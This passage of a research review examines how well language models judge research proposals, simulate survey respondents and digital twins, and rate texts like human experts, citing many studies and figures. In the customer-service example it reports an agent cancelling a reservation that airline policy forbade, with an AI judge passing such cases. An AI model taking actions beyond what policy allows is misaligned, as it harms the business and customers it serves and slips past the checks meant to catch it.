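Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, although both they and the human researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

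Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions. To reach only 60% overall, it must have been right on about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question, where guessing would get about 9. Its errors there were therefore systematic, and it probably chose the proposal that answered the question most directly while the experts wanted something else. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap with people, and a mistake this specific looks fixable.

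Example verdicts helped less than they helped LitJudge. They improved some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' written justifications often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The people could discuss the proposals with a colleague before settling on the scores used as the answer key, while each model worked alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or tools to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and said the models couldn't search the web. The 77% also applies only to pairs selected because one expert had a strong view, so experts can't be expected to agree this often about proposals in general.

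### Do stronger models make closer judges?

The results on debate speeches only partly support the hope that these problems will disappear as models improve. The smallest models were the poorest judges, but above 7 billion parameters, performance improved less regularly with size. OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models in the study, did worse than several weaker ones, and in the kappa comparison Qwen 7B and 14B beat GPT-4o.

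On research proposals, general ability was a poor predictor of how well a model matched the experts. Even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. Baig and colleagues had models compare two proposals and also score proposals one at a time. Only Fable 5 improved with extra effort on both tasks, rising from 46% to 58% when scoring one at a time. Each model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test can't establish small differences between models.

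When the score depends on experimental results, the best model does better than human experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The study recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each of its eight tasks as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing power for its experiments and at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The margin of error on the saving in computing power is wide, from about 1.2 times to 4.4 times.

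Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on TasteVal, but adds that the benchmark has serious critics and that some of the score might come from leaked information.

TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills. TasteVal supplies the problem and rewards good experiments, while the safety researchers also had to decide whether a problem was worth working on. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals in the final test to see which succeed, so the researchers' preferences are still opinions. If a model's choices differ from theirs, the proposals it favors may have merits that the researchers missed. That would make the model more useful for choosing research projects, but no better at predicting the researchers' choices.

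## Simulated survey respondents and experiment participants

A survey answer describes the person who gives it, unlike a grader's mark, which describes an essay. If a pollster wants to know whether a retired miner trusts the government, only the miner can say. Some researchers and companies now have a language model answer as the miner and thousands of other people, and use its answers as data about the public. Others have models play the participants in psychology experiments. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that one start-up that simulates people's decisions has raised $100 million.

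Models have predicted the average results of many experiments well. They have been much worse at predicting how a particular person will answer or how much people disagree, and they often show effects that people don't.

### Giving the model a person to play

The simplest method is to describe the person's demographics to the model. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the usual prompt contains a participant's demographic details, the question with its answer options and an instruction to reply in a fixed format. For example, a researcher might tell the model that it is a 46-year-old woman from Georgia with a college degree who usually votes Republican, give it a short article about flood damage, and ask it to rate its support for a tax to pay for flood defences from 1 to 7, replying with only the number.

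To simulate an experiment, a researcher runs the prompt with hundreds of profiles, half with the article and half without it, and compares the two groups' average answers. Researchers call the simulated participants a silicon sample.

A digital twin simulates one real person. Its prompt contains that person's words, such as a long interview transcript, or their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Developers can also train a model on records of how people behaved in past experiments, so it relies less on what it learned from general text.

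### An average, an effect, a spread or a person

Suppose 100 people rate their support for a new tax from 1 to 7. Half answer 2 and half answer 6, so the average is 4. After reading an argument for the tax, everyone answers one point higher, and the average rises to 5.

A model simulating the same 100 people answers 4 every time before the argument and 5 every time after it. Both averages are exactly right, and so is the treatment effect, the one-point difference that the argument makes. But the model's answers don't vary from person to person, although the public is sharply divided, and its prediction for each person is two points off.

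A model can also preserve the division in people's answers but get the average effect wrong. If it had answered 1 and 5 before the argument and 3 and 7 after it, every answer would have been within one point of the real one, but the average would have risen from 3 to 5, double the real effect. A team therefore has to check a simulation on the same quantity it plans to use.

### Predicting the effects of survey experiments

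Early tests used a few famous experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had models play whole samples of participants in four classic studies, and the models reproduced the findings of three. They did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's rough guesses average out to a good estimate because people make different mistakes.

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that later appeared in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes the human results more trustworthy than usual. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond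 to the materials in each condition, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. Its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. But the correlation only measures whether GPT-4 predicted larger effects for treatments that had larger effects, and it systematically overestimated their size. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* points out that GPT-4 also did poorly at predicting differences between groups. A campaign could use such predictions to choose between two messages, but they would be a poor guide to which message works better on women than on men.

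Correlations were also low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. But *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy at predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics. The two results are compatible because predicting an outcome is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Accuracy was also uneven, and was particularly poor for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

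### Effects that people did not show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had models repeat 156 published experiments from psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review by Hullman, Broska and colleagues of the evidence on simulated participants, reports that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

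The high rate of false positives makes the model's correct positives much less useful. Suppose a researcher uses the model to test 100 hypotheses, 30 of which are true of people. At these rates, it would find an effect for about 24 of the 30 true hypotheses (81%) and 58 of the 70 false ones (83%). Of those 82 hypotheses, 24 (29%) would be true, about the same share as in the original 100, so the simulation would not have helped the researcher identify the true ones.

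Both percentages are the highest that any model reached, and they may come from different models, so this is a pessimistic case. Some of the human results may also be wrong, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, but such misses are unlikely to explain most of the 83%.

The narrow spread of simulated answers probably explains part of it. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the variation inside them. With $n$ participants in each group, the usual test statistic is

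$$t = \frac{\text{difference in averages}}{\text{standard deviation}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

and a value above about 2 counts as significant. Say that 100 people in each group differ by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then $t$ is about 1.4, and the researcher reports no effect. If a model reproduces the 0.3 points exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, $t$ is about 4.2. The simulated effect is the right size in points and still leads to the opposite conclusion.

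Models were worse at replicating interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when praise motivates beginners but not experts. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reports that models in Cui and colleagues' study replicated 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%.

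The predicted effect sizes in Cui and colleagues' study had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the human ones, compared with 0.85 in Hewitt and colleagues' study. (The summary by Hullman and colleagues lists the two figures together.) Model error may not explain the whole gap. If the human effects in Cui and colleagues' collection came from smaller and noisier experiments, even a perfect simulation would match them less closely.

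### Digital twins of 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to predict individuals' answers. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each full transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games and completed five experiments.

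The twins gave the same survey answer as their person 69% of the time. People's own answers also change, and when the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives the study's headline result:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85$$

This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but much of the 85% doesn't depend on knowing the individual. A model given only someone's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure, or roughly 58% in raw accuracy. Adding a two-hour interview produced about 11 more correct predictions per 100 questions. That is a real gain, and most of it remained when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, which left an accuracy of 0.79.

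The interviews also made the twins' personality scores more accurate, but they did not clearly improve predictions of behaviour. In the economic games, where participants could win real money, the twins' average error was no smaller with an interview than with demographics alone.

In the five experiments, the twins showed the same four effects as the human participants and, like them, did not show the fifth. Human and simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.98, but nearly all of that comes from one experiment, whose effect was more than ten times as large as any other. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.75, based on only four experiments. The simulated effects were larger than the human ones in all five experiments, and in one they were nine times as large (2.97 compared with 0.33).

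### The same people, asked something new

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public dataset for building twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other topics. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering the questions over four rounds. Twins built from these data were 72% accurate on held-out questions, or 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the participants showed.

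Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, then ran 19 new studies with the same participants. These covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers on each outcome, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also tended to give higher answers.

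| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A twin given 500 of a person's answers was hardly more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given only demographics. But the extra answers did help the twins rank people. For example, if two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4, a model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

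Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone rates their family as more important than their local football team, so a model that gave the same generic answers for everybody could score well by that method. Its correlation across people would be zero, and that is the measure that matters to a researcher who wants to know who will buy a product or vote for a candidate.

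The twins weren't reliable for averages either. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as accurate as asking ten people.

These results came from GPT-4.1. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Future models may improve on this, but greater ability could also make some predictions worse. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites experiments in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretically best decision than to the decisions people made.

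### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

Binz and colleagues (2025) took the third approach and trained a version of Meta's Llama, called Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. They tested how well it predicted the responses of participants left out of its training data, and then responses in experiments left out of that data. In another test, Centaur continued from its own earlier choices, so its errors could build up over a whole session. They also found that its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than the original Llama's did. They concluded that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language.

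*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes this using small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. For instance, people judge a nurse who lied to spare a patient very differently from one who lied to scare a patient, though the wording differs by one letter. On items with such changes, the answers of several models, including Centaur, diverged noticeably from people's.

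Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, and these performed worse than the ones built on GPT. The researchers mention Centaur's older Llama base model and their own formatting as possible reasons, so the result doesn't establish how good Centaur is at the laboratory tasks it was trained on. But it is evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment described in ordinary language, because the new studies were experiments and surveys in that form.

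More varied training data may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On entirely unseen studies, their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers. This improves the spread of answers, which prompts alone have done little to fix.

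### Too uniform within groups, too different between them

Like simulated patients, simulated survey respondents vary less than real people. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes.

Models also tend to exaggerate how much groups differ. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, and that the parties are the same size. A model that reports 90% and 10% will get the combined figure of 50% right, but it will put the share of Republicans who disagree with their party at 10% instead of 40%.

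The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested synthetic surveys in September 2026. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. The project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

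Giving a model more information about each person should reduce stereotyping, and in Park and colleagues' study the interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and political groups. But Peng and colleagues' digital twins still relied heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given 500 past answers differed by 0.13 from answers generated from demographic profiles and by 0.25 from the real people's answers. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

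Hullman and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, models asked to speak as members of a social group gave answers closer to what outsiders expect of that group than to what its members say. In the other, models were less consistent when playing someone whose views don't fit the stereotype, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration. This matters because surveys are often run to find out how common such people are.

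Simulated respondents can give consistent answers that still differ from people's. In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to 310 characters played by GPT-4. The answers formed a coherent and reliable set of personality dimensions, but these only partly matched the six that the original study found in people.

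### Have the models already read the results?

Famous experiments are described in many textbooks and articles, so a model may reproduce a finding because its training data included it. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them. Their digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version.

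In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Answers to the first two questions appear constantly in published polls, so a model can roughly reproduce them from its training data. Verasight, the company behind the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but the pattern agrees with the academic studies.

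An election is a cleaner test because nobody can have read the result beforehand. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points in a typical race, versus 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. With only 14 races, the difference could be due to chance.

Memorisation can't fully explain Hewitt and colleagues' correlation, because it held up on unpublished studies. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned something general about how Americans respond to survey materials. Few other researchers have made this check. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants. Of these, only Hewitt and colleagues' study compared predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions for the same scenarios.

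### Validating first and simulating afterwards

Many researchers show that a model matches people in one study, then suggest using it in place of people in related studies. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". For example, some researchers found that models behave like people in trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes to get some back. They argued that models could therefore help study human trust more broadly.

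Hullman and colleagues argue that a match between simulated and human responses in one setting can't justify substituting a model for people in another. Drawing on work in econometrics, they set out two conditions for the substitution. First, the model must not have trained on the scenarios being studied, because its accuracy on familiar scenarios would overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Second, the model's errors must not change the researcher's estimate, and even small errors can change it.

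Errors that differ between groups can create a false difference between them, as with the mislabelled tweets about one politician. If Democrats and Republicans both give $20 to charity on average but the model predicts $21 and $19 respectively, each prediction is only 5% off, but the simulation shows a false $2 gap. Simulating more donors would only make that gap look more certain.

Researchers can't rule out such errors without human answers to the new question, and once they have those answers, they hardly need the simulation. The uses that sound most attractive are the hardest to check, because human data for them are scarce or missing. For example, Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate small minorities, elites, people from the past and participants in experiments too unethical to run. Models also tend to be less accurate for groups that are poorly represented online.

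The argument shows that simulation is not guaranteed to work, but not that it will usually fail. GPT-4's results on 70 survey experiments make it reasonable to expect it to predict the direction of many effects in another experiment of the same kind. It is much less reasonable to expect this for a field experiment, or for a difference between ethnic groups, where the model has already done badly.

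Researchers can generalise more safely from tested cases to new ones if they define in advance all the cases they care about. Suppose they list 200 versions of a game that differ in the number of players and the money at stake, then run a random 30 with people. Even if the model has memorised some versions, its accuracy on those 30 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 200, but not on a different game.

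Without such a list, the researcher has to assume that the model makes the same errors on new questions as on old ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) states this assumption and makes its estimates for new questions conditional on it.

Another option is to collect some human answers to the new question and use them to correct the simulated ones, as researchers do with a model's labels. So far, this has only slightly reduced the number of human answers needed. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given alone.

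### Simulation before a human study

Simulated participants are easier to justify when researchers will later test real people. Researchers can try out a questionnaire on a model to find confusing instructions, or simulate responses to fifty versions of a message and test the best five on people. A pilot study with 20 volunteers is also a poor way to find the best version, and it costs much more than the simulation. Hewitt and colleagues' results directly support using simulations to choose among messages, because that choice depends more on ranking the messages correctly than on estimating their effect sizes accurately.

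Many effects in social science are small, and a small bias in the model can hide or reverse them. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects. Cui and colleagues' study also found a high rate of false effects, so a model may let most bad ideas through.

When laboratories use a model to choose which ideas to test on people, the human study will reveal a false effect, but a good idea that the model rejects may never be tested. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations along with the human results, which would gradually show how far to trust a model's ranking. Laboratories could also test a few of the rejected ideas on people to see how many good ones the model discards.

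Supporters expect the simulations to get better. In July 2025, Stanford University (2025) quoted the researcher Anthis as saying that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. The Pew Research Center's poor results came 14 months later, but they concern opinion surveys, and the best evidence for simulation has always come from experiments. Pew also objects to simulated polling because the point of a poll is to ask real people what they think, and better models wouldn't remove that objection.

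## What agreement with human ratings can and cannot show

An AI judge's ratings can closely match people's even when the two don't measure the same quality, though researchers usually treat a close match as a sign that they do. Psychologists have long had this problem, because they also measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

Suppose a hospital has a language model rate the clarity of its leaflets from 1 to 5. The model gives longer leaflets higher ratings because of their length, but nobody at the hospital knows this. Longer leaflets usually explain medical terms, so patients also find them clearer. The model's ratings therefore correlate at 0.5 with patients' ratings, and the hospital concludes that the model can recognise clear writing.

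### Ideas from psychological testing

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several ways of validating a test. In one, criterion-oriented validation, the researcher measures the outcome of interest separately and computes its correlation with test scores. This works well for a test meant to predict who will finish a training course, because finishing the course is what the researcher wants to know about. The hospital used the same method, but patients' ratings are only one sign of how clear a leaflet is.

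For a quality with no such outcome, Cronbach and Meehl recommended predicting how it would relate to things researchers can observe, then testing those predictions. They called this web of predictions a nomological network. For example, patients with a clearer leaflet should make fewer mistakes about the dose. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" should raise the clarity rating, and printing a paragraph twice should not. The hospital's model would raise its rating after both edits because both make the leaflet longer, so it would be wrong about the second and right about the first only because of the added length.

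Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test such networks themselves, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a measure should not correlate too strongly with measures of something else. To check this, the hospital could have patients and the model rate how detailed each leaflet is, as well as how clear it is. The results might look like these invented ones.

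| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's clarity and patients' clarity | 0.5 |
| Model's clarity and patients' detail | 0.7 |
| Model's clarity and model's detail | 0.9 |
| Patients' clarity and patients' detail | 0.4 |

The 0.5 is less impressive than it looks by itself, because the model's clarity ratings follow patients' opinions of detail more closely than their opinions of clarity. The 0.9 means that the model barely distinguishes the two qualities, although patients do.

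Campbell and Fiske also wanted the agreement to come from independent methods. If the hospital had checked its model against another model that rewards length, the two would have agreed closely, but the hospital would have learned only that its ratings were reliable.

Samuel Messick later argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score. The hospital's model might be good enough to flag leaflets that are too short to be useful. It would do badly if the hospital paid staff a bonus for high ratings, because they would learn to pad their leaflets, and longer leaflets would no longer be clearer. The same could happen if developers used the ratings to train a model that writes leaflets. The original check couldn't have revealed this, because nobody was yet writing to get high ratings.

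### A judge with the wrong question

A withdrawn result on teams of AI agents shows how easily this happens. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) examined teams of three agents that planned a trip together, with the wrong destination in one agent's instructions. The judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including sentences in which an agent reported that a teammate had named the wrong city. When every agent could read the others' messages, the average share of facts that their messages got wrong appeared to rise from 28.9% to 55.4%, as though the false information were spreading.

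Rodrigues then had judges from three companies separate what an agent asserted from what it attributed to others. The 26.5-point increase became a change of −2.1 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, the same three judges produced a 20-point increase. The fault was in the question, so more capable judges would have confirmed the mistaken result. People haven't checked the new labels yet, so the correction also relies on AI judges.

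### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

The test by small edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, gives each judge two scores:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{edit leaves the construct alone})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{edit changes the construct})$$

$S$ measures invariance and $R$ measures sensitivity, and a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. A judge that calls every leaflet clear scores 1 on $S$ and 0 on $R$, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit scores 0 on $S$ and 1 on $R$. Both average 0.5, though neither has to read the leaflet. The hospital's model would keep its verdict if someone changed the font, but it would also keep it if someone replaced plain words with jargon of the same length.

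Most earlier research on bias in AI judges tested only whether their judgments stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of two answers. A judge free of every such bias could still fail to detect changes in quality.

The construct in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study finds that a forecasting method may help in one river basin. One kind of edit widens the claim's scope to "may help in all basins". Another strengthens the claim to "definitely helps in that basin". The control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

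Three people judged whether each of the 478 edits changed the claim, without knowing which sentence was the original. Had a language model made these judgments, the experiment would have tested models against models. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

They dropped both types of control edit that lengthened sentences, because the annotators disagreed about them too often. Some of the padding added a claim, such as that a fact is well known. The final test therefore can't show that a judge ignores length, and the hospital's model could pass the invariance half of it. This probably matters little for the judges in the study, whose grades correlated only weakly with sentence length (0.03 to 0.11).

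The researchers tested seven judges in four domains. They asked each judge for a grade instead of a yes or no, then set the cut-off for a changed verdict so that every judge had an $S$ of at least 0.90. The average $S$ was 0.945 and the average $R$ was 0.319, which means the judges wrongly changed their verdicts on about 5% of the control edits but missed about two thirds of the changes that human readers had confirmed.

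The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561 and an $S$ of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had an $R$ of only 0.093. All seven judges detected a wider scope more often than a stronger claim (0.383 versus 0.262 on average). They did worst on edits that removed a cautious word such as "may", detecting 21% of them.

The average for $R$ is low partly because the cut-off is strict. A looser one would catch more real changes but produce more false alarms. A judge with a coarse grading scale may also detect a small change and still give the same grade. All seven judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, so the figures may understate how well the strongest current models would do. But evaluators often choose inexpensive models as judges because they have thousands of texts to rate.

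### Consistent verdicts that miss failures

A judge can also be consistent yet fail at an ordinary task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used 2,160 customer service conversations from τ²-bench. Like its predecessor, τ-bench, this benchmark checks the final database against the correct outcome. A company running a real service has no such answer key, so Im had GPT-4.1-mini read each transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

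When the judge read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In one conversation where they disagreed, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel it, but the agent did so anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark marked this as a failure, while the judge passed it.

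The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and 96% of all conversations. A judge that passed everything would have matched the benchmark 53.4% of the time, less than three points below the actual judge. Kappa between the judge and the benchmark, calculated from these counts, is about 0.07. The 98.2% rate at which the judge repeated its verdicts is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that passed about 95% of conversations at random would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time.

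The benchmark could have been wrong, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations. The benchmark matched their final labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. People confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a change when it should have made none, and the judge passed all 11.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. The judge still passed all 11 cases when Im gave it the company's policy. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. The policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

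### Different models, the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as with the panels of Claude copies that judged debates. When $n$ equally accurate judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is ever worth more than two.

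In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), which they later extended, Rao and Callison-Burch looked for shared errors on nine sets of texts that people had already judged. They compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They expected Jev's different design to produce different mistakes.

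On all seven sets where people had mostly used a rating scale, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For a collection of chatbot replies, their average kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. On the 12 errors in each set about which Jev was most confident, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The share would have been 50% if their errors on those texts had been independent of Jev's.

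Some of these answers may not be wrong. Among texts rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. But shared errors were also more common than expected across all of Jev's mistakes, by 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the set.

The models may also have lacked information that the raters had, because the raters followed each benchmark's own instructions while the models used criteria that the researchers had written. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4% of the ratings from Jev or any of the language models. If the raters applied the top levels more generously than the wording suggests, any model that relied on the wording would mark too low. Giving the models a few sample essays with their marks might then help more than adding ten more judges, though the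 researchers didn't try this.

Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges' verdicts into panels, and no typical panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Other studies have found some benefit. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites one in which a panel of small models from different families tracked human raters better than a single large model. Baltes and colleagues describe another in which a majority vote of three models labelled app reviews slightly better than the best of the three. A mixed panel is still a reasonable precaution because voting can remove errors specific to one model, such as a preference for its own writing, though it can't remove a misunderstanding that every member shares.

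### Single texts and averages

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on whether researchers compare single texts or averages. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026), three AI judges rated 2,500 replies from 25 language models on five qualities, such as how guarded or wordy they were. The study also recruited 151 people, who rated 300 of the replies.

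The correlation between people's and judges' ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. For each model's average ratings, it ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores.

Averages agree better mainly because they cancel some of the noise in individual ratings, as they did with the experts on business advice. If two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.2, and a judge's had a correlation of 0.8 with the opinion they share, the judge's correlation with one person's ratings would be about 0.36. The average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of

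$$\frac{10 \times 0.2}{1 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

and the judge's correlation with it would be 0.8 × √0.71, or about 0.68. The judge is exactly as good as before, but the human standard has become more precise.

Errors on single replies can cancel out in an average over many texts. The average can therefore be enough for a developer who wants to know which of two models is more guarded in general, but a filter that decides which replies to block has to be right about each one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with identical settings. The overall score changed by about one point between runs, but the win, tie or loss changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Someone who wanted only the overall score could accept that, but someone who used the verdicts as training data would have unreliable labels.

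AI judges can agree with experts on single texts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested how AI agents plan experiments, the correlations between AI judges and two experts on single reasoning traces were 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.65 between the experts.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the hospital averaged its model's ratings over a hundred leaflets from each writer, the wordiest writer would still come first. Contreras may have found a real example. The 25 models also filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and their answers about how responsive they were correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A team that checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have thought it fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations is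 only just significant (p = .042) and was one of several that could have been tested, so it justifies caution but doesn't establish a bias.

### When people are the standard

Human ratings are also flawed, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the AI judge is wrong. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people comparing the same ideas agreed only 44% of the time. Two AI judges agreed 82% of the time, and a person and an AI judge agreed about 64% of the time. People and AI judges rarely preferred opposite ideas, so in many of their mismatches one of them must have called a tie.

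Noise in human ratings can make a judge look more biased than it is. In the study by Contreras, the AI judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras treats this as evidence that AI judges rely too much on length. But the human averages for wordiness had a reliability of only 0.31. Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

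$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}} \approx 0.79$$

The estimate is rough because it uses only 25 models, but it suggests that people and AI judges may differ much less than the figures of 0.44 and 0.87 imply.

Bias in human ratings is harder to deal with because averaging doesn't remove it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained a simple program on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. The program correctly predicted 67.4% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the better answers also tend to look different, or people chose partly by appearance. In both cases, a judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing what the answers say.

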